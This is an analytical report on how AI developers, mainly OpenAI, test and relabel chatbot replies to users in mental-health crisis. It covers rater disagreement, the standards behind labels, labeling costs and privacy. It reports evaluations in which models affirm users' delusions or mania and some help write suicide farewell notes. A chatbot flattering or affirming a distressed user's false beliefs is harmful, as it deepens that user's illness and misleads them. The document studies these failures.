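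In the August set, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm, with violations rising from 3.3% to 9.9% of replies. OpenAI still released it, having seen no increase in undesirable replies during online trials, and said it would investigate why the results differed. Good online results had also outweighed doubts about a model in April 2025. The online evidence was better suited to the question this time because OpenAI counted undesirable replies instead of measuring how much users liked the model's replies. However, undesirable replies are rare enough that a trial could still miss them.

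Compliance looks higher when measured per reply than it would per conversation. If 98.1% of replies comply and violations are independent of one another, about 17% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one violation. At 90.1% compliance, about 65% do. Violations probably cluster in the hardest conversations, which would lower these figures. Even so, one reply agreeing that aircraft can insert thoughts could matter more to the user than nine careful ones.

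Alongside these stress tests, OpenAI began estimating how new models would behave in ordinary use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took real conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply, had the new model write another, and labeled the result automatically. These steps are very close to relabeling, though OpenAI describes the process only as a test. The test shows that OpenAI can process real conversations this way, so a technical obstacle does not explain the lack of detail about training. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

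OpenAI later tested for signs of self-harm or planned violence that become clear only from the wider context of a conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains over earlier models on these tests, both with and without a safeguard that carries over warning signs from a user's other conversations. OpenAI also built protections for teenagers into the model's main training, including protections against the model presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

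### From avoiding violations to helping

All these scores count policy violations, but a reply can break no rule and still be of little use. The blogger thezvi complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures on mental health and self-harm cover only policy violations, when what matters most is whether the reply helps or harms the user. If training on relabeled conversations uses the same pass-or-fail standard as the tests, an excellent reply to the aircraft user will earn the same reward as one that is merely allowed, unless a separate score measures helpfulness.

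OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts and released it on September 23, 2026. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the company argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and applied broad criteria fixed in advance. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else, where a good reply needs accuracy, practical judgment and respect for the person's ability to make their own decisions.

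A machine-generated Chinese news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, to which clinicians from 22 countries contributed. If this is accurate, it averages a little over four criteria per conversation and follows the same approach as HealthBench. Developers could use a collection like this for rewards as well as testing, just as researchers trained chatbots on HealthBench's rubrics, but they would then need a different test to find out whether the training had worked.

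*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study from outside OpenAI, had already used clinicians to pick out 610 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations as relevant to mental health. It compared 20 models on them with a panel of three AI judges from different companies, and the leading models were statistically tied. A benchmark on which the best models tie can confirm that they are broadly competent, but it gives a developer little help in choosing between two training methods.

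### How the results look from outside

Independent tests are the best check on whether OpenAI's graders score its models too favorably, because people outside the company write the criteria. In August 2026 Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI models, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. AI judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

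The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%. These results support OpenAI's claim of a large improvement since GPT-4o, using criteria that OpenAI did not control. The test cannot isolate the effect of the October update, because its models span more than two years of releases. The upper end of the newest models' range is also much worse than OpenAI's 98% pass rate, partly because Transluce counted conversations and OpenAI counted replies.

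Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes. An ordinary helpfulness reward could encourage this, since the model is competently doing what the user asked.

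Two other evaluations from the autumn of 2026 reached different conclusions. *K-Bench* (2026) concludes that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns. It covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, but does not list delusions in its scope. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. Transluce had found that newer models connect users with human support much more often than older ones did. These last two findings are compatible if the older models rarely did so.

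### Anthropic and Google

The high rates for Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 show that the problem was not limited to OpenAI or its April 2025 reward. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their consumer chatbots differ from the versions developers use. This cooperation made the tests more realistic, but it concerned the models' behavior, not the labels that had shaped it.

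Anthropic's published work on training starts from general principles. Anthropic has released the constitution it uses for Claude, and *Teaching Claude Why* describes how researchers rewrote replies to fit that document and what happened when they skipped this step. OpenAI gave less procedural detail about its October update. But the people asking for advice in Anthropic's experiments had ethical dilemmas, not delusions, so the work does not show how Anthropic handles a conversation like the aircraft user's. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in cases where the chatbot may have distorted someone's beliefs, while OpenAI's October documents include no such analysis.

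OpenAI's October documents describe clinical content but not the labeling procedure. Google researchers explain a labeling procedure in their comparison of AI and human feedback, which has no clinical content.

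## Whose standards does the new label carry?

When a developer overrules the aircraft user's thumbs-up, the new label carries the standards of whoever wrote the rule, drafted the rubric or rated the reply. The developer's choice of judge matters because competent judges can give different labels. Psychiatrists disagree about what a good reply looks like, and there is no profession whose verdict on religious or political beliefs everyone accepts.

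### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages. The messages covered risks such as suicide, delusions and eating disorders, and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies.

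The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practicing on other replies. They then worked separately, without knowing which model had written which reply, and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or error. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor.

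| Factor | Reliability | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
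| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Over all factors together, reliability was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between replies.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists diverged most on suicide and self-harm. Their ratings of replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts lay 0.598 points from their average, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. That gap is probably real but may be small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26 points). But ratings diverged slightly more for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602), and nearly as much for those that risked colluding with delusions (0.564). The aircraft conversation is therefore on one of the topics on which these psychiatrists agreed least.

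Interviews after the ratings suggested why. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasized cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

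Their conflict is clearest in their views on boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and more practice with the scale would not have settled which one a chatbot should follow.

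### How much of the disagreement is principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from incompatible clinical outlooks, not measurement error. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where C's stated rule explains C's ratings, but weaker elsewhere. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study cannot separate an outlook from a personal habit such as generous marking. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so their consistency is also unclear.

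On the rubric's harm scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Yet the researchers interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm, which they say fits C's strictness on other factors. Under the rubric as written, those scores mean that C thought the replies were safer than A or B did. If the psychiatrists also read the scale in different directions, some of their disagreement was measurement error after all.

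A low reliability score can also overstate the problem for training. This version of the intraclass correlation treats a generous rater and a strict one as disagreeing even if they rank the replies in the same order. It also falls when the replies are similar, because the raters then have little real difference to detect.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) illustrates the second effect. Four raters scored 449 days of model behavior, including how far each model had come to recognize a clinical problem. Four of the models never got past the first stage. The raters agreed most on these models, yet a related reliability coefficient for them was around zero or below.

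Across all the models, agreement among the raters was 0.82 on recognition, measured with the same coefficient Jafari and colleagues used, but only 0.59 on the models' recommendations and 0.51 on their interpretations. People can therefore agree well about replies to delusions when the replies differ widely and the question is concrete. They agree less about what the chatbot should advise, which is much of what a labeler has to decide.

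### Why 71–77% is a different kind of number

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. These percentages include agreement by chance, so they can't be compared directly with 0.269.

Suppose two clinicians each approve 80% of replies, but choose them at random. They would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% without having any standard in common. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

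kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

If the clinicians agree 74% of the time and chance alone would produce 68% agreement, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.19. If each clinician approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as "fair" but didn't publish a reliability coefficient or the share of replies the clinicians approved, so nobody outside the company can convert the agreement rate to kappa.

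The answer options and the pass mark also affect how often raters agree. OpenAI's clinicians had two options, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had five. On boundaries, psychiatrist A used only ratings of 3, 4 and 5, while psychiatrist C rated 92% of the replies a 2. A developer could use these ratings to report that the two agreed on at most 8% of replies, by setting the pass mark at 3, or on at least 92%, by setting it at 2.

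Neither team reports how often two clinicians prefer the same reply to the same message, which would be a more useful figure for training on preference pairs.

### What an average erases

Developers commonly turn several ratings into one label by averaging them. Suppose three psychiatrists with outlooks like those above rate reply B to the aircraft user, along with a vaguer reply that comforts the user and avoids the subject of aircraft:

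| Psychiatrist's outlook | Reply B | Vaguer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 5 | 3 |
| Engagement | 4 | 3 |
| Cultural context | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.3** | **3.0** |

Reply B has the higher average, but its 3.3 looks like mild approval from everyone, although nobody gave it a 3. If the developer compared the lowest ratings instead, the vaguer reply would win, 3 to 1. The method of combining the ratings determines whether one expert's strong objection can outweigh two experts' approval.

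A reward model that receives only the average, 3.3, also cannot learn the reason for the objection. The third psychiatrist may have given reply B a 1 because it never mentions that it comes from an AI and assumes the user has a doctor they can afford and trust. Two extra sentences might have addressed both points without bothering the other psychiatrists.

Clinicians sometimes give sharply different labels to the same chatbot reply. Bentley and colleagues tested chatbots' replies to suicide risk and counted 229 disagreements between clinicians. In the most common kind, which made up 27.5% of the disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". The midpoint would be "suboptimal", which neither chose. Overall agreement was fairly high, so such splits were a minority of the study's ratings, but a single label is most misleading in these cases.

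Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes a chatbot makes and who bears the risk. Strict boundaries may protect someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot, but may drive away someone who has no other support. A developer who averages the views for and against strict boundaries still chooses between these users, without saying so.

### When a user says that God speaks to them

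Clinicians at least share a profession, but some users' beliefs fall partly or wholly outside its scope. Suppose a user writes that God speaks to them in prayer and this morning told them to forgive their brother. They ask whether to call him. The chatbot replies that reconciliation clearly matters to them and suggests a way to open the conversation, without commenting on whether God spoke. The user gives the reply a thumbs-up, which the developer wants to replace with a more considered label.

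| Standard | What the judge looks for | Label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Signs that the voice may be a symptom | Incomplete, because it does not ask whether the experience is new or frightening, or whether the user is sleeping |
| Religious | Respect for the user's faith and guidance within it | Good, or incomplete if the user's tradition expects believers to test such a message with scripture or clergy |
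| Autonomy | Help with the user's own question, on the user's terms | Good, because it answers what the user asked |

Adding a sentence that recommends a psychiatrist might raise the clinical score. It would probably lower the other two, since the user asked about a phone call and may feel that the chatbot has mistaken their faith for an illness.

A careful clinician might also object to the extra sentence. Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a belief does not count as a delusion if other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept it, as they might an article of religious faith. The manual also notes that hearing God's voice is a normal part of religious experience in some cultures. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 likewise directs clinicians to consider cultural norms before they diagnose a psychotic disorder. Clinical standards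 therefore already take religious context into account, and a label that treated every divine voice as a symptom would apply them poorly.

Applying this distinction requires information that a chatbot may not have. A psychiatrist can ask which church the user attends, whether others there describe similar experiences, and whether the user's family has noticed a change, but a judge labeling one stored message cannot. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study made the related point that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply and may each imagine a different person.

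The distinction is also harder to draw online. The aircraft user could find a forum whose members all believe that aircraft are targeting them. If any group of believers counted as a subculture, joining the forum would turn a delusion into an accepted belief. Few clinicians would accept that, so somebody has to decide which communities count, and this is partly a social judgment.

The three standards agree much more if the user has not slept for four nights and the voice has told them to stop taking their medication. A clinician and many clergy would want urgent help for the user, and a defender of autonomy could argue that illness may be impairing the user's ability to choose. A useful labeling rule would therefore depend on sleep, fear, dangerous instructions and sudden change, and give little weight to the word "God".

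A rubric designed for psychosis can miss this point because its criteria presuppose psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested AI judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Its seven criteria include whether a reply validates the delusion, embellishes it, challenges it or fails to refer the user to help. The judges' agreement with a human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

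Those figures show that some AI judges can apply the criteria fairly consistently. But if a detector mistakes a churchgoer for someone with psychosis, such a judge will reliably penalize the reply about the brother for failing to refer the user. The criteria also don't specify how directly a chatbot should disagree. Most of the seven describe faults, and if challenging a delusion also counts as one, reply B would lose marks for telling the aircraft user plainly that they are wrong.

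### What OpenAI counts as ungrounded

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses some of these questions and states that the company trains its models to follow the document's principles, so the wording can affect labels. In October 2025, OpenAI made some existing goals more explicit, including that its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress.

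The aircraft user meets both parts of that description. The user who hears God in prayer shows no distress, so the goal should not apply. Whether their belief is "ungrounded" depends on the judge, since a secular judge might use the word for any claim to hear God and a believer would not. If a label writer forgot the part about distress, the chatbot could learn to question ordinary prayer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision on August 18, 2026, which clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". No outsider can check a user's premise that God spoke this morning. But the user can decide whether to call their brother without anyone settling whether God spoke, so a label need not reward the chatbot for raising that question.

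On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the whole document around five values. Models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. In the case of the brother, professional norms might favor asking about sleep, while the norms of the user's church might favor taking the message at face value.

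In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. An AI judge that used the Model Spec to label the prayer conversation would probably have to choose between the values itself, as would a judge working from a short constitution.

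### Political and moral beliefs

OpenAI's stated aim on politics has been fairly stable. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that objectivity remains a strong default in the October 2026 version. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. By that standard, a label should mark down a chatbot that infers a user's politics from earlier messages and agrees with them.

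A single label can still mix facts with values. Suppose a user is certain that officials rigged their country's last election and that citizens therefore have no duty to obey the government. Court records and recounts may provide evidence about the first claim, but the second is a moral question on which reasonable people differ. A reply might correct the first claim and then either present several views on the second or lecture the user about it. If a judge records only that the lecturing reply is better than some other reply, the label doesn't show the reward model whether the judge preferred it for the correction or the lecture.

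The diagnostic manuals do not help here. Millions of people may share the belief about the election, so it would not count as a delusion even if it is false. A developer who applied the clinical test to political claims would therefore excuse popular errors, while treating every disputed political view as a false belief would train the chatbot to correct users on matters of opinion. Scoring factual accuracy separately from fairness towards competing values avoids both mistakes, although somebody must still decide which claims are factual.

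### Standards that nobody chose

Standards can also enter the labels without anyone choosing them. Mu and colleagues give the example of annotators at OpenAI who favored replies with a US suicide hotline number, which they say shows how annotators fall back on their own biases when instructions leave something open. The annotators were probably trying to reward practical help, but a reward model trained on their rankings could learn that the American number improves a reply, whatever country the user is in.

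This is hard to spot in an audit because annotators from the same country might all prefer the reply with the number. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't prove that a label suits the people who will receive the replies.

OpenAI's model reply to the aircraft message from October 2025 is better because it offers the 988 crisis line only "if you're in the U.S." This avoids misleading someone in Nigeria, but it doesn't give them a number to call. A label that rewarded replies that name a suitable local service would help them more, provided the chatbot knew where they were or asked.

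Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on what counts as an unsafe request and how the chatbot should respond. They do not specify who these stakeholders are, and they describe policy design as out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a paper about training, but the grader's high accuracy meant only that it matched the researchers' reading of a policy. A grader could be just as accurate in applying a policy that suited only American users.

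A small team can also set standards through the categories it chooses. Chi and colleagues developed their nine measures of emotional support with one clinical psychologist on the research team. Their categories help separate comfort from agreement, but another team might have added a measure of respect for the user's religion. Omissions can set standards too, as when TherapyGym's researchers dropped two skills that their practitioners disagreed about.

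### Keeping disagreement in the reward

One remedy is to stop forcing experts into a single verdict. Jafari and colleagues propose that raters state their clinical outlook before they begin and that developers store each rating with that outlook attached. The developer could then train a separate score for each outlook and combine them openly:

reward = (weight 1 × safety score) + (weight 2 × engagement score) + (weight 3 × cultural score)

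With equal weights, this gives the same result as averaging, 3.3 for reply B in the invented example. But the weights are now visible, and the developer can change them without collecting new ratings. A crisis line could give safety more weight, while a service for a particular community could favor its own clinicians. Jafari and colleagues also point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater would judge a reply and the developer chooses the panel whose judgments are used.

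Storing three verdicts only postpones the choice among them, because the chatbot still has to send one reply. Whoever sets the weights or picks the panel makes that choice. A general chatbot may lack the information to distinguish a user in crisis from one who is merely curious, so no fixed set of weights will suit everyone. Three psychiatrists are also too few to establish how someone holding "the engagement view" would judge a new message.

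A simpler method keeps the split as a soft label. If two of three experts prefer reply B, the label is 0.67, and training pushes B's score toward about 0.69 points (the natural logarithm of two) above the other reply's. This stops the reward model from becoming too confident. But the label is the same whether all three experts are mildly unsure or two are certain and the third strongly objects.

Developers can also keep separate scores for separate qualities. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), six licensed clinicians compared two models' replies one criterion at a time and could declare a tie on each. This method would show a developer when a reply won on one quality and lost on another. Separate scores don't resolve conflicts within a criterion, though, and psychiatrists A and C disagreed most on one factor, boundaries.

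Another proposal is to treat disagreement among experts as a warning, in which case the system could send the case to a human reviewer or behave more conservatively. Human review makes sense when a developer is preparing labels, because a reviewer can examine the reasons on each side. But defaulting to caution isn't neutral when the dispute is about whether caution would drive the user away, because it favors the view of the psychiatrist who puts safety first.

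### Clinicians from more countries

Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists all trained in the United States. A wider group would be more likely to notice a useless phone number, or to know that in some places people in distress turn to a religious leader before a doctor. OpenAI's network is much wider, with nearly 300 clinicians who have experience in 60 countries, but that still averages only about five people per country. OpenAI has not published how many clinicians from each country took part or how it settled disagreements between them.

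Adding raters also makes an average look more reliable without resolving any dispute. The reliability of an average of k raters is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater. With Jafari and colleagues' overall figure of 0.269, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525. Ten similar raters would give about 0.79, and thirty about 0.92, which would count as excellent. Yet those thirty might still disagree about whether a chatbot must always declare that it is an AI. Their average would then be a steady measure of how many raters in the pool hold each view.

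Who is in the pool therefore matters more than how large it is. If 25 of 30 clinicians come from countries where people seldom speak of hearing God, the five who know communities where this is common will rarely change the label. A developer could give local clinicians more say over messages from their own region, but it would need to know where the user lives, and people from one country may have very different beliefs.

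### People who have been through it

People other than clinicians also have relevant knowledge. Jafari and colleagues say that patients, caregivers, peer support workers and community health workers may judge a reply differently. Someone who has recovered from a psychotic episode may know which words would have made them stop listening. That knowledge is directly relevant to psychiatrist B's worry about the person who closes the chat, because a clinician can only estimate from outside what would make someone do that.

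Former patients understand the experience but, unlike the user whose thumbs-up the developer wants to replace, do not currently hold the belief under discussion, so they have less reason to reward agreement with it. MentalHealthBench already tests whether replies respect people's own decisions, and former patients would be well placed to judge this.

But people with relevant experience do not share one standard either. Someone whom treatment helped may want the chatbot to recommend a doctor early, while someone with memories of involuntary treatment may see the same advice as a threat. Those willing to spend hours reading messages about psychosis may also be unrepresentative, and the work could distress them. They might miss faults too, since Chi and colleagues' lay raters often overlooked endorsement, although people with relevant experience might do better. They could judge tone and respect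 while clinicians judge risk, so that each group judges what it knows best.

### Asking the public

Developers could instead ask the public to set the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organizers kept principles that had support across groups with different voting patterns, combined them into a constitution, and trained a model on it. That model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and its general ability was similar.

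This shows that public principles can work in training. It also gives people outside a company some influence over standards that affect them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar aim of AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

But a search for broad agreement tends to leave out the difficult questions. Most people might support the principles of respecting users' beliefs and telling the truth, but neither would settle what to do about the aircraft or the voice in prayer. The AI judge would still have to interpret both principles. Small groups also have little influence. If a religious community makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of its members, and the other 990 might regard its practices as signs of illness.

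OpenAI's 2025 work on public input was closer to labeling. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbots' replies to questions involving values, then compared the rankings with its Model Spec. It found that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. Rankings of replies are more informative than votes on general principles because they show what people want when two principles conflict. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which criticisms to adopt, so the public's role was advisory.

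How a developer asks people about their standards may matter as much as whom it asks. Community Alignment's annotators favored agreement much less than Chatbot Arena's voters did, so a developer could get quite different "public" standards from two reasonable surveys.

### Letting users choose within limits

If no standard suits everyone, users could select their own. The Model Spec of October 2025 assigned each instruction a level of authority. Users cannot override root-level rules, which mostly prohibit serious harms. An explicit request can change a user-level default, and context alone can change a guideline. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version keeps essentially the same arrangement.

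The user who hears God could then ask for an answer from within their own faith, and another user could ask the chatbot to leave religion out. This respects people's differences without a panel having to decide which religion is right. It also fits a warning in the new Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. Developers who relabel conversations run a similar risk, because they replace what a user said they liked with someone else's view of what was good for the user.

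For a model to respect users' choices after training, the reward data must reflect those choices. If every stored copy of the prayer conversation is labeled by one clinical standard, the reward model may learn to score the clinical reply higher even when a user has asked for a religious one. To prevent this, the developer would need versions of the same message with different instructions, and a different reply marked as better in each.

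The aircraft user's case shows why users' choice of framework needs a limit. That user might ask the chatbot to answer as someone who believes them, which looks much like the religious user's request. If the chatbot agreed, it would give reply A again, now with the user's explicit consent. Refusing requires a rule that users cannot override, and someone has to decide which beliefs that rule covers. The rule could depend on danger and distress, so that the chatbot adopts a user's framework until there are signs that doing so is hurting them.

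In the same passage, OpenAI suggests a middle course for ordinary decisions, in which the model considers how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately, and helps them reflect without treating its prediction as their decision. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. A label based on this approach would reward a reply that gave the user a good reason to reconsider and left the choice to them. Such a label suits the email and perhaps the call to the brother. It helps less with the aircraft, because a person in the middle of a delusion may be unable to reconsider the belief however well the chatbot presents the reasons.

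## What does relabeling cost, and what can be said for discarding?

Under any standard, someone has to relabel thousands of replies, and relabel them again when the standard changes. Clinicians are expensive, and other labelers are less reliable. Relabeling also means that more people read private conversations, and a chatbot trained on the new labels may annoy or hurt people who were never in danger. Discarding the conversations avoids much of this.

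### The price of 10,000 labels

Published prices are scarce. The clinicians in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* earned $300 an hour for comparing pairs of replies, but the study doesn't report how long a comparison took. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI estimate that their general annotators cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. In a sample budget, they assume $0.05 for a label from a language model given similar human-labeled examples.

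The estimates below use these prices and several assumptions. A clinician takes three minutes to read a conversation and score one reply, which costs $15. For general annotators and the AI judge, scoring one reply costs as much as comparing a pair. In the mixed method, the AI judge labels everything and three clinicians separately score a random 5% of the replies. The estimates exclude the cost of recruitment, training, software and writing rules or rubrics.

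| Who labels 10,000 replies | Judgments | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians per reply | 30,000 | $450,000 |
| Three general annotators per reply | 30,000 | $3,000 to $21,000 |
| AI judge alone | 10,000 | $500 |
| AI judge, with clinicians checking 5% | 10,000 by the judge and 1,500 by clinicians | $23,000 |

These estimates depend most on the assumed three minutes per reply. At one minute, the clinicians' bill falls to $150,000. At ten minutes, which an hour-long exchange like the aircraft user's might well need, it rises to $1.5 million, and the mixed method costs $75,500. The AI judge's cost is also uncertain. If it checks a dozen criteria in separate queries at $0.05 each, 10,000 replies cost $6,000.

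Finding the clinicians may be harder than paying them. At three minutes per reply, 30,000 judgments take 1,500 hours, so six clinicians each working five hours a week would need almost a year.

A 5% check gives a fairly good estimate of the judge's overall error rate. If clinicians disagree with the judge on 15% of the 500 replies, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But if only 25 of those replies concern delusions, the margin for delusions is about 14 points. A developer would do better to choose a set number of replies from each kind of conversation than to sample at random.

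Using clinicians' time doesn't guarantee agreement, either. In the psychotherapy study, six clinicians compared replies to 100 posts. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Excluding ties, the AI judge matched the clinicians' majority on 71.6% of the safety comparisons, while individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues 80.0% of the time.

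The judge chose the same chatbot in every comparison of overall preference, so it would have scored just as well without reading the replies. It scored 70.3%, against a clinician's 65.5%, and a developer who looked only at those percentages might conclude that the $500 option was as good as the $450,000 one.

Money spent on instructions may improve a reward model more than the same money spent on extra raters. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators clean three similar datasets. When the annotators saw only the conversation and two replies, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. Adding a description of the task and of what a good reply needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. A full protocol, which let annotators use search engines and language models, raised it to 3.2 points.

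### Paying for the same labels twice

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August and October 2026, and each revision can make old labels wrong. Suppose a revision changes the right label for 2,000 of the 10,000 replies. Having three clinicians relabel each one would cost $90,000. The AI judge could relabel them for $100, but clinicians would need to check its new labels. The precision of that check depends on the number of replies they read, not the share, so an equally precise check would again take 500 replies and cost $22,500. The mixed method would therefore cost about a quarter as much as using clinicians alone, compared with about a twentieth in the first round.

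A new chatbot creates a different expense because it writes different replies, and a clinician's score for an old reply is little help in judging a new one. A rubric attached to the user's message is a better investment because it can also be used to grade replies from later models, although it needs upkeep too.

In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI adjusted its HealthBench scores for length, since longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria. The adjustment moved GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five models listed, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9. A developer who had used the unadjusted scores as a reward would have been rewarding length. OpenAI also reported a low score for GPT-5.5's handling of hateful content, but explained that it came from translation requests that broke no policy. Someone had to investigate to find that out, however little effort the original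 grading took.

### What users have agreed to

OpenAI lists information that users provide among the sources of GPT-5.5's training data. It filters the data to reduce personal information, and it states that its tests on de-identified conversations comply with its privacy policy. Users who accept such a policy agree to some uses of their data, but the aircraft user, who was pleading to be believed, probably did not expect three psychiatrists to read the exchange. By giving a thumbs-up, the user rated the reply but did not give permission to be studied.

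Researchers usually ask for more explicit consent. In the psychotherapy study, 335 people who had recently had a mental disorder read an information sheet before answering a survey, and a university ethics board approved the work. The researchers still did not publish the answers. They printed one example profile, with an age range, gender, ethnicity, diagnoses and opinions about AI, and replaced its values so that nobody could recognize a participant.

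Removing names from a conversation is useful but limited. Liu and colleagues had a language model scan their 40 million preference pairs for personal information, and it flagged about 28,000, or 0.07%. They examined the pairs with the highest sensitivity scores and found that over 93% contained only indirect identifiers, such as an age or a birthdate, or fictional usernames. This is reassuring for a collection made up mostly of factual questions and code, but in a disclosure of illness, indirect details can be enough to identify someone.

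Suppose the aircraft user mentions that they are a nurse in their forties who lives under the flight path in a town of 20,000 people. If 1% of residents are nurses, a fifth of those nurses are in their forties, and a tenth of that group lives under the flight path, about four people fit. If the user also mentions a hospital stay last March, probably only one person fits. A developer can make the job, age and place less specific, but has to keep the illness, because the label is about how the chatbot responded to it.

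Blurring details can also distort the labels. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification process made GPT-5.5 seem to invent facts more often than it did. This may be because a reply looks invented if it mentions something the process deleted from the user's message. Removing direct identifiers seems to do less damage. When Liu and colleagues removed or swapped the personal information in flagged pairs, their reward models still chose the right reply more than 99% of the time.

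The cheaper labeling method is also more private, because with a 5% check clinicians read 500 conversations instead of 10,000. Discarding is more private still, since no clinician reads any of them, but a detector still has to classify each user's messages as possible signs of illness. Removing a conversation from the reward data also doesn't delete it from the company's servers.

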